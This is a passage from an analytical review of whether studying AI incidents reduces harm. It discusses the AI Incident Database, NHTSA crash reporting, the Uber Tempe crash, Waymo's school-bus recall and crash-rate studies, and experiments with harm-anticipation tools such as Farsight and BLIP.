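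The comparison cannot show that unknown developers are more forthcoming than known ones, because when nobody knows who is responsible, the tagged responses come from victims and lawmakers. The numbers are also small, since 29% of 48 is about 14 incidents. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, so the tags may over-represent recent kinds of harm such as deepfakes. The low number of official explanations is harder to dismiss, although a company may have published one that nobody submitted.

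Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that the victim's status matters. Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month when it harmed another organisation, but published only a blog post after Tay offended users. Public pressure sometimes led to concrete change. Detroit police, for example, changed how they use facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. That is evidence of the third step in learning from failure, a change in design or procedure, but the reports do not show whether false arrests became rarer.

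### Why a rising count settles little

The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 65% from November 2023 to March 2025. People were using AI more during those 16 months, which could explain some of the increase. AI may also have become more dangerous, and editors may have found a different share of what went wrong.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a database receives 100 reports in one year, each about a separate incident, while people use AI systems 10 million times. Reporters and editors catch 10% of incidents, so the true number is 1,000, or 100 per million uses. A few years later the database receives 200 reports in a year and people use the systems 40 million times. The change in the true rate depends on the share of incidents that now reach the database:

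| Share of incidents reported | True number of incidents | Incidents per million uses | Change from the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 25 | Down by three-quarters |
| 10% | 2,000 | 50 | Down by half |
| 5% | 4,000 | 100 | None |
| 2.5% | 8,000 | 200 | Doubled |

Reports have doubled to 200 in every row, while reports per million uses have fallen from 10 to 5. Without an estimate of the share of incidents that are reported, neither figure shows whether AI has become more dangerous or safer.

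The share of incidents that databases record could easily rise or fall. More public interest in AI might lead journalists to cover incidents they would once have ignored. But a type of failure that was news in 2016 may be too familiar to report ten years later, even if it still harms people. The count would probably also fall if the lead editor of the AI Incident Database took a year off.

A rising incident count is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that studying failures makes AI safer. Researchers can learn more when an independent source records how much a system is used. With self-driving cars, for example, they can compare crashes with miles driven. For chatbots, a public database would need usage figures from the companies and a separate way to find incidents that never reached the press. Researchers could, for example, survey a random sample of users about harm and check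 how many of the cases appeared in the database.

How often a failure occurs matters less to someone writing a safety test. One well-documented arrest over a mistranslated greeting is enough reason to check whether translation software turns greetings into threats. But a manager who has time to fix only one of two problems cannot safely choose the one with more database entries.

### When a known failure happens again

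Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, list pairs of similar failures to show that developers do not always learn from the past:

- Google software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta software labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021.
- Microsoft's Tay repeated hate speech in 2016, and a chatbot from the South Korean company Scatter Lab used offensive language towards LGBTQ people and people with disabilities in 2020.
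- Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles in 2018, and one hit a stationary roadworks vehicle in 2022.
- YouTube recommended violent and inappropriate videos to children in 2017, and TikTok recommended dangerous "blackout challenge" videos to young users in 2021.

These pairs show that publicity about a failure does not reliably prevent another like it. Feffer and colleagues believe a major reason is that practitioners do not know about earlier harms. They cite a 2019 survey in which over half of machine learning practitioners said they had found serious problems only after releasing a system. That is evidence of poor foresight, but not necessarily of ignorance about earlier harms, because people can miss a problem in their own product even when they know a competitor had one.

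The image labels have several possible explanations. Meta's engineers may not have known about Google's error, may have known but tested for it with too few or unsuitable images, or may have thought it a low priority. An incident database would help most in the first case. It might also help engineers choose better test images, but it would not make the problem a priority. The Tesla crashes fit Feffer and colleagues' explanation least well, because the company almost certainly knew about collisions involving its own cars. Facebook's translation software also failed again in 2020, three years after the "good morning" arrest. Paeth and colleagues cite an entry for an offensive translation relating to the Thai king's birthday ceremony.

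The two image-label failures are separate incidents under the AI Incident Database's criteria because they involved different systems. The press accounts may describe similar harm, but they do not establish that the causes were similar. Too few suitable training images or a badly chosen list of labels could produce the same insulting label, and each problem would need a different fix.

The pairs also leave out successes. If ten companies read about Google's error and nine of them avoided repeating it, the public record would contain only Google's failure and the tenth company's. To measure recurrence, researchers would need to list comparable products released after a known failure, find out which teams knew about it, and test every product for the same fault. The pairs cannot show whether the database works either, because it had been public for only about a year when Meta's failure occurred.

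### What companies record for themselves

Companies keep incident records that do not depend on journalists. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines the symptoms, causes and repairs of incidents in Microsoft's services. Infrastructure, the underlying computing equipment and software, was the main source of problems in services that run language models. The time engineers needed to contain an incident also differed markedly between generative AI services and other cloud services.

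Most of the service failures that Microsoft's engineers record would never enter the AI Incident Database. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out service failures, even those that draw many complaints, unless they have serious consequences, such as interrupting emergency care. Microsoft's engineers record causes and repairs because they have to restore the service. They have less reason to record what happened to a person who acted on a wrong answer while the service was running normally. An internal archive could therefore be far more detailed than a public database and still miss the harms that most concern a human-centred designer.

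Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues' finding that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the Microsoft incidents they studied. Other companies may differ, but the figure suggests that a company that relied on alarms and closed its reporting channels could learn of many failures late or not at all.

People can report only the failures they recognise. A customer notices when a chatbot stops responding, but the officers who read "attack them" in Hebrew had no reason at first to report a translation error.

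## Self-driving cars and crash reports measured per mile

Self-driving cars are a better test of learning from failure than most AI systems because researchers can calculate crashes per mile driven. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, public agencies investigate some failures in depth, and Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, publishes its mileage.

### The federal reporting order

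The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle safety and recalls, first ordered companies to report these crashes in 2021. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person remains responsible.

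| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report for this alone |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
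| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

Companies must report a crash if the driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. They must report even an unverified allegation of a crash, such as one in a lawsuit or a news story. A late or false report can cost them up to $27,874 a day. However, they can ask NHTSA to keep their narrative of the crash confidential, which is the part of the report most likely to help an outsider understand the cause.

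The order does not require companies to report mileage, so its data alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. Several organisations asked for changes in 2026, but NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) kept the requirements as they were. The agency describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for defects and says it can request mileage when it investigates. It also declined to require reports of near misses, because that would mean extra work for companies. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, had already complained that the 2025 version no longer required some reports and did little about companies that underreport.

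The system can work quickly for a collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA opened an investigation the next day, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

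Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison starts from the moment the child appeared. NHTSA is also asking how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time, when a careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was in control, with a backup driver behind the wheel. The failure was easy to notice, but the NTSB, which investigates road crashes as well as aviation accidents, took 20 months to determine its cause.

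When the preliminary findings came out, KQED reported that the backup driver had told investigators she had been watching the car's self-driving interface and had not been using either of her phones. But according to the NTSB's final account, she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

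The car combined radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. But WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's software did not recognise Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian, and that Uber had not designed the braking system to avoid an imminent collision. The car depended on its backup driver in such an emergency, and the NTSB found that Uber supervised its drivers poorly.

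The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate safety procedures, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's impairment and choice of crossing place, according to AZPM. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company. He called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports. A company that read only the probable cause might just hire a more attentive driver. The contributing factors suggest more useful fixes, such as checking whether drivers are watching the road and giving the car a way to brake when they are not.

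The board made six recommendations to Uber, NHTSA, Arizona and an association of state motor vehicle administrators. It wanted NHTSA to require a safety plan from any company that tests automated cars on public roads, and to review the plan before testing begins or continues, according to ISHN.

Fortune (2019) reported that Arizona suspended Uber's testing in the state, and that Uber said before the NTSB's final meeting that it had made critical improvements. NHTSA issued its reporting order in 2021, but the order differs from the review the NTSB had asked for because companies send their reports only after a crash.

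The Tempe case does not show whether harm fell. One death is too few for a rate, and a count of Uber's later crashes would mean little without the miles its cars drove under the new procedures. The investigation did provide an unusually full account of the cause, which helped make Macrae's detailed analysis of the crash possible.

### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its signals on. In September 2025 the Atlanta station WXIA-TV broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA (2025) thought it very likely that they had done this before.

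In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded more cases, and the school district told Waymo that it had documented 19, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. No car hit anyone, so the reporting order did not require Waymo to report these events, and regulators learned of them from a television station and the school district.

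Waymo's own monitoring had also found a case. The company traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of its cars in mid-September. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

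This is a far more specific explanation than Facebook gave for the "good morning" mistranslation, and it suggested a specific repair. Waymo changed the software so that getting out of the way would no longer take priority over staying put for a school bus. The filing gives the sequence:

- 22 September: a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on, the earliest case Waymo later linked to the fault.
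- October: engineers looked into a rise in such events and identified the behaviour.
- 30 October: a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release.
- 5 to 17 November: Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles.
- 2 December: its safety board decided to file a recall, which it did on 10 December.

The fleet had the fix eight weeks after the earliest known case. Waymo could move this fast because it owns the cars, controls their design and can update them remotely, and because its own employees found the cause. The recall put the cause and the repair on the public record, but it changed nothing on the road.

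The school district had also proposed the simpler measure of having Waymo stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off students. A district spokesperson said that Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The measure would have worked whatever the cause turned out to be, but Waymo would have had to suspend service twice a day.

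### After the fix

The violations continued. By late January 2026 Austin's schools had documented 23, and CBS News reported at least four since the November update. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month.

One of the later cases had a cause that does not appear in the recall filing. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the morning of 12 January. An empty, oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from elsewhere. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

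A parent in Austin could reasonably call this a repeat of the same failure. An engineer might not, since the software had stopped correctly and asked for help. The November repair addressed software that wrongly determined the car was in the way, and would not have corrected a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The preliminary account does not explain why the assistant got it wrong. The video may have been unclear, the assistant may have been in a hurry, or the question may have been unsuitable for someone working remotely. Each would need a different repair. Waymo could also program its cars to stay stopped whenever their sensors detect an extended stop arm, regardless of the assistant's answer.

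Five human drivers passed the same bus while it was stopped. Waymo has said it is confident that its cars do better than people around school buses, and that Austin once recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. But people drive many more miles in Austin than Waymo does. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group encountered. Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week nationwide, but that figure is too vague to give a rate.

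On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had made significant improvements and "received no citations since March 2026".

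The repair did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The period after the fix is much longer than the period before it. If, to use invented numbers, there were 20 violations in the two months before the fix and 30 in the following year, the monthly number would have fallen by three-quarters even though most violations came afterwards. The rate per mile would have fallen further, because Waymo's mileage grew from about two million miles a week in autumn 2025 to roughly 3.5 million in the first half of 2026 in its four longest-established cities.

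Waymo's statement about citations is weaker evidence than it sounds, because police do not issue a citation for every violation and did not issue one for the event of 22 September. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. NHTSA says it will examine the causes of the later incidents. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a result in early 2027.

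### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers'

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison appears to be Kusano and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It is Waymo's own research and covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the study's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes than with human drivers.

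Waymo has since applied similar methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The newer figures, published on the company's website, are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
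| Airbag deployment in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

Over that distance, the benchmark implies about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo had about three.

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark for reported injuries, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. If Waymo made this adjustment by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the unadjusted benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

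Readers may object that Waymo chose the methods. Waymo says it publishes the identifying numbers of the crash reports it used so that others can repeat the work. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation, published its own study. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. According to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*, the study compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

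The two sets of results agree less well on individual cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes than human drivers had in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate in Austin, where the sample was small, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo's figures for reported injuries show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). Its injury rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, but its human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco. IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for what police record may have affected the San Francisco result. The overall reduction compared with human drivers looks well supported, but its size in any one city depends heavily on the benchmark.

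The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two other limits of the IIHS study. Waymo did not use freeways without a driver in those years, so the study does not measure how it would perform on them. Robotaxis also often drive empty, which lowers the number of injuries because nobody is inside to be hurt. This probably explains only part of the gap, since Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

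Streetsblog called the human standard "way too low" in a headline. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and a city could reasonably expect more from a machine. A study of insurance claims partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, which is a harder standard but still not limited to sober, attentive drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those cars, according to a summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

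None of this can be extended to other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it can cover every company that files reports on automated driving. This method can show that intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers, but not whether any company's cars crash less often. IIHS wants a national system that collects mileage as well as crashes. Its researchers had to read crash narratives by hand, and they warn that doing so will become impossible as fleets grow.

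### Does the lower rate come from studying incidents?

A low crash rate shows that Waymo's cars are safer than the benchmark on the roads they use, but not why. The cars have sensors that people lack, never drive drunk, and benefit from data gathered over millions of uneventful miles. Waymo also chooses where they operate, and its adjustments for location may not remove every resulting advantage.

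Waymo's injury crash rate gives little sign that learning from later incidents made a large difference. In an earlier study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, the rate of crashes with a reported injury was already 80% below the human benchmark. At 271.3 million miles, it was 82% below. If studying incidents on the road had been the main source of safety, the gap should probably have widened more. But the comparison is rough, because Waymo entered new cities and changed its benchmarks in the meantime. Waymo may have needed to keep learning just to hold its rate steady in harder places. Engineers may also have studied many failures during testing, before the count of driverless miles began.

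Crash rates also miss some of the failures that matter most to designers. The August 2025 release made Waymo's cars more dangerous around schoolchildren, but it caused no collisions, so it did not raise the crash rate. Someone watching only that rate would have had no reason to investigate and could not have seen that the repair helped.

The school bus case could provide a more direct test. Waymo installed the fix gradually between 5 and 17 November, so for 12 days some cars had the new software while others had the old. Comparing the two groups would rule out most other explanations, since they drove in the same weeks with the same sensors. Citations would be too rare to compare, because Waymo linked 12 to the fault over about seven weeks, or roughly three per 12 days even without the fix. Waymo could instead count every time a car began to move before a bus had put away its stop arm, whether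 or not a police officer or bus camera recorded it, and divide each group's total by the number of stopped buses it met.

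## Experiments with designers and users

Waymo's gradual update could have shown whether cars behaved better with a repair than without it. Researchers have tried similar comparisons with people. They ask designers to list what could go wrong with a product, give them past failures or some other help, and see whether the list grows. Participants are trying to notice harms before they happen, which is a version of the first step in learning from failure. The sessions end long before anyone releases a product, so they cannot show whether the help reduces harm.

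### Farsight

Many people, some with no background in computing, now build software by writing prompts, which are instructions to a language model in ordinary language. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that warns prompt writers about possible harms while they write.

Farsight converts the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, and compares them with the numbers for more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database. A symbol above the prompt shows how many reports resemble it, and becomes more noticeable the closer the resemblance. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with headlines from up to 30 similar reports. Below the headlines, a language model lists possible uses of the product, each with a possible harm. The full version, unlike the lighter Farsight Lite, also has a diagram that branches from the product to its uses, then to the people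 affected, then to the harms. Users can edit or delete any branch and ask the model for more.

The warning symbol indicates risk based on how closely a prompt resembles old news stories, so it depends on what the press covers. A prompt for a chatbot may trigger a strong warning because journalists write about chatbots so often, while a prompt for something new and dangerous may trigger none.

The experiment involved 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Wang and colleagues divided them into three groups of 14. One group used Farsight, one used Farsight Lite, and one used a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on anticipating harm with a list of 20 types of harm. Everyone did three tasks:

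1. They spent up to 10 minutes listing possible harms from a tool that shortens emails, with no help.
2. They spent up to 25 minutes on software that detects toxic text, using the tool or guide for their group.
3. They spent up to 10 minutes on a tool that summarises articles, again with no help.

Participants did the first and third tasks unaided, and the tasks were similar, so the difference between the two lists of harms gives an idea of what people had learned. On average, participants who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms in the third task than in the first, those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer.

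Practice probably doesn't explain the gains, because the guide group had just as much practice. Fatigue may explain part of the gap between the groups. Three people in the guide group listed fewer harms than before, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide had tired them out. The researchers also tested each group's change against zero instead of comparing the groups directly, which is weaker evidence that Farsight works better than a guide.

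The lighter version did slightly better than the full one on the unaided lists, although Wang and colleagues write that the full version was more effective on all measures. With 14 people in each group, the gap is too small to rank the two. Participants liked the diagram, but these results don't show that it taught them more than the sidebar did.

In longer sessions, 28 of the participants used both the guide and one version of Farsight. They finished with about four more harms with Farsight than with the guide. This comparison is less informative because the totals include harms that the language model wrote and the participant accepted.

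### Longer lists of uncertain quality

A longer list is useful only if the extra harms deserve attention. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the 989 harms that participants had collected. Three raters scored each harm for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had led to it. Neither the average likelihood nor the average severity changed significantly in any group.

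The raters agreed so little that this result is hard to interpret. Kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation. On a scale from 1 to 4, the three raters gave this harm 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood, and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. With ratings this inconsistent, the researchers could have missed a modest rise or fall in the quality of the lists.

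Wang and colleagues also recorded how participants reasoned aloud. At first, most started from a problem with the technology, such as a summary that got the facts wrong. Later, more started from a person using the product in a particular situation. One participant read a generated example of harm in which software unfairly rejected job applicants, and reasoned that the company's efforts to hire a more diverse workforce would suffer too.

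A human-centred designer would want this change. But the written guide also moved people in that direction, though less strongly, by asking about customers and other affected people, so designers can apparently learn to think about users without reading about incidents.

### What produced the gain

Farsight showed incidents and generated harms together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Earlier ratings suggest that the generated material contributed more. Before building the final tool, Wang and colleagues showed their ideas to 10 people at Google and asked them to rate how helpful each idea would be from 1 to 5. Uses generated by a language model scored 4.1, and related incidents scored 3.3. A feed of the latest incidents scored 2.4, lower than a cartoon-style assistant like the one once in Microsoft Office.

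Several of the same 10 people had said real examples of harm would help them. The difficulty seems to have been finding the right example. In the main experiment, participants again rated the incident panel lower than Farsight's other features. Some said the stories had little to do with their prompt, or that they would have to stop and read a whole article. For the software that detects toxic text, the panel often showed a report about bias in sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. Some participants saw at once that their own software might have the same bias, while others passed over the story. For a maths tutor, the panel showed general articles about chatbots making things up.

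These ratings measure what people liked, which can differ from what helped them. A headline that someone barely notices might still make a danger seem real. To test what helps, researchers could divide people into four groups that see incidents alone, generated harms alone, both, or neither. This experiment would need many more participants. If the change in the number of harms people listed had a standard deviation of about two, comparing two groups would take roughly 60 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one harm.

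The experiment also provides little evidence about the third step, changing the design. Some participants volunteered repairs, such as an appeals process for people whose posts the software removed, and one said they would reconsider whether to build the product at all. Others felt anxious because Farsight described many harms and offered no way to prevent them. One warned that people have an "empathy quota" and that the tool might use it up on less important problems. Wang and colleagues compare this with hospital alarms, which staff learn to ignore when most require no action. They added links to safety resources after the experiment, but did not test whether these helped.

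The Farsight researchers tested participants only once, right after they used the tool, and acknowledge that measuring any lasting effect would require a longer study. The result is also early, since the paper's examples use PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. A newer model would probably write a better list of harms, which would make Farsight more useful but the incidents less likely to add anything.

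### BLIP

Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) relied much more heavily on past events in *BLIP*, a website that collects undesirable consequences of digital technology from magazines such as WIRED and MIT Technology Review. A language model picks out relevant articles, summarises each consequence in a few sentences, and assigns it to one of 10 areas of life, such as health or politics. The collection covers more than AI, and when the researchers first tested it, it dealt with social media, voice assistants and virtual reality.

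In the first of two studies, nine computer science researchers listed undesirable consequences of the technology they worked on. They started from memory, searched online when they ran out of ideas, and used BLIP when they ran out again. Only new consequences counted at each stage.

| Stage, in order | New consequences listed (average) | Minutes spent (average) | Consequences per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
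| Memory | 6.11 | 7.52 | 0.81 |
| Online search | 3.88 | 8.23 | 0.47 |
| BLIP | 7.00 | 10.52 | 0.67 |

The last column divides one average by the other. People spent longer on BLIP than on searching, so BLIP's advantage is smaller per minute than in total, but it is still ahead.

All participants followed the same order, which makes the three results difficult to compare. BLIP came last, after people had used up the obvious answers, so the order probably put it at a disadvantage. But by then they had also been thinking about the subject for a quarter of an hour, which may have helped. Pang and colleagues could have tested the effect of order by letting half the participants use BLIP before the search.

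The lists were also more varied with BLIP, covering an average of 5.00 areas of life, compared with 4.11 from memory and 2.78 from searching online. A researcher who had written several papers about social media and mental health named mostly health problems from memory and kept to health when searching online. With BLIP, they added consequences for privacy, the economy and free speech. People searching online choose their own search terms, so they tend to find more of what they already had in mind.

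Pang and colleagues credit part of this effect to the 10 categories, which participants praised. But the software chose the same category as the researchers for only 38% of the articles they checked, so the variety of the examples may have mattered more than the category labels. The summaries were better, with 42 out of 50 judged accurate.

BLIP's test was easier than Farsight's in one respect, because participants could copy consequences from the screen while they wrote. Farsight's participants had to work without the tool. BLIP's result shows that its collection contained harms that specialists had failed to list, but not that participants became better at anticipating harms after they closed the website.

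The second study was closer to ordinary work, because six doctoral students used BLIP to look for consequences relevant to their own projects. They bookmarked an average of 7.67 articles in about 13 minutes. One was building a device to record the heart's electrical activity, and read in a summary that wrist devices lose accuracy when people move around, which an engineer could test directly. Another, whose software adapted to each user's preferences, read an article's argument that too much personalisation might reduce creativity. The student had not thought the feature could do any harm, and said the team should perhaps think about it more.

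All six participants agreed that BLIP would be useful to other people in their field, but only four agreed that it was useful for their own project, and three expected to use it again. One student said they had learned a lot about social impact, but that their research "primarily focuses on building a technical system" and they weren't sure that considering the consequences was their job.

These studies give some support both to McGregor, who blames ignorance, and to the sceptics, who blame a lack of incentive. BLIP's participants discovered harms they had not known about. In the earlier design study for Farsight, none of the six people without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harm when they wrote prompts. But one of them, a software engineer, reported using compliance tools only when required. A better collection of failures would not reach that engineer unless the employer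 made people use it.

The two BLIP studies had 15 participants in all, recruited through the researchers' personal connections and university message boards. The studies give a reasonable account of how a collection of past failures can help, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much it would help an average developer.

### A class that read the AI Incident Database

Feffer and colleagues used incidents from the database, without any generated harms, in an 80-minute class for a graduate course on AI and society at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student received a different page listing 10 incidents, chose one that caught their attention, and noted who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened afterwards. Teams of four then looked for a recent incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it.

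Thirty-six students answered at least one of two questionnaires, before and after the class, and 30 answered both. Two-thirds said the exercise had increased their motivation to take the course. The rest reported no change, in some cases because they were highly motivated already. Both questionnaires also asked which value was most urgent for the responsible use of machine learning:

| Most urgent value | Before | After |
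|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 12 |
| Fairness | 9 | 6 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |
| Accountability and governance | 3 | 6 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Performance and efficiency | 0 | 1 |

The totals moved towards safety and accountability, but 18 of the 30 students gave the same answer both times. The change was not statistically significant. If the class had no real effect on students' priorities, a shift at least this large would still occur 22% or 34% of the time, depending on the test. Feffer and colleagues point out that such tests usually need hundreds of participants, so the class was too small to rule out a real change.

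The study had no control group, and the students knew that their instructor was studying the exercise. They also discussed the incidents with one another. A student who moved from fairness to safety may have been persuaded by a teammate, by the instructor's introduction or by a report of a car crash in the database.

The contents of the database may well have influenced the shift. Of the 31 incidents that students chose to examine, 16 concerned safety and eight concerned fairness. Feffer and colleagues suspect that the many reports of crashes and malfunctions drew attention to safety, and that the lack of consequences for those responsible drew attention to accountability. The students' notes are consistent with this, since for about half the incidents they wrote that there had been no response or that they could not tell. One student said, "It struck me how few incidents had been truly resolved."

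If so, the students were responding sensibly to what they read, but that depended on journalists and volunteer editors. A database full of incidents involving biased hiring software might have moved the same class towards fairness, which could be a more useful lesson for someone who goes on to design hiring software. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning students pages about different kinds of incident and checking whether their priorities differ accordingly. The class came close to this design, since each student had a different page, but 30 students are too few for a convincing answer.

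Prior knowledge may also have affected what students took from the incidents. Half of the 10 students with earlier training in AI ethics chose accountability after the class, compared with one of the 20 without it. A newcomer may focus on the harm itself, while someone who has already read about biased algorithms may notice that nobody was held accountable for it. The groups are small, and Feffer and colleagues advise against reading much into any of these differences.

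Most students continued to believe that engineers should prevent harm, but using the database in class did not give them a clearer idea of how. This is unsurprising, because the editors' short descriptions seldom explain why a system failed. A longer exercise on one well-investigated case, such as the Tempe crash, might have taught them more about causes and repairs than a page of 10 brief records.

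### RiskRAG and the choice of a model

Farsight's participants complained that it identified harms without suggesting remedies. *RiskRAG* (2025) does both. In a preliminary study, 16 developers said a useful risk report would list risks specific to the model, in order of priority and tied to real uses, with actions to reduce them. The tool drafts such a report from existing model cards and 649 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

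In a preliminary study, 50 developers had to argue for adopting an AI model in a hiring application, where a mistake could deny someone a job. They read a RiskRAG report and an ordinary model card, and 74% preferred the report for this task. In a larger study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for work in the media industry. With the RiskRAG report, people in all three groups decided more cautiously and gave better arguments for their choice.

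Choosing a model is a real design decision, so this study gets closer to the third step than a list of harms does. If a newspaper learns that one model tends to produce false quotations, it can choose the other. But participants made their choice as an exercise, and more caution can lead to a worse decision. For example, a cautious team might reject the safer of two models because its report is more candid.

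The incidents were again only one of several differences. The RiskRAG report also differed from the ordinary card in its layout, its suggested remedies and its inclusion of risks from other developers' cards. The comparison shows that the report as a whole helped people reason about a choice, but not how many of them would have reasoned just as well from a report without the incidents.

### Telling users where an AI fails

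Knowing how a finished system fails may also help the people who use it, if they learn when to doubt its output. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 participants. The tasks were to detect fake reviews, classify satellite images and identify birds, each with advice from an AI system. Some participants also received short descriptions of how well the AI performed on particular groups of cases.

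These descriptions could make the person and the AI more accurate together. People became better at recognising the AI's mistakes and relied on it more where it was more accurate than they were. Measuring accuracy is closer to the fourth step than counting imagined harms is, because wrong decisions can cause harm. But the tasks had clear right answers, and mistakes such as misidentifying a bird harmed nobody.

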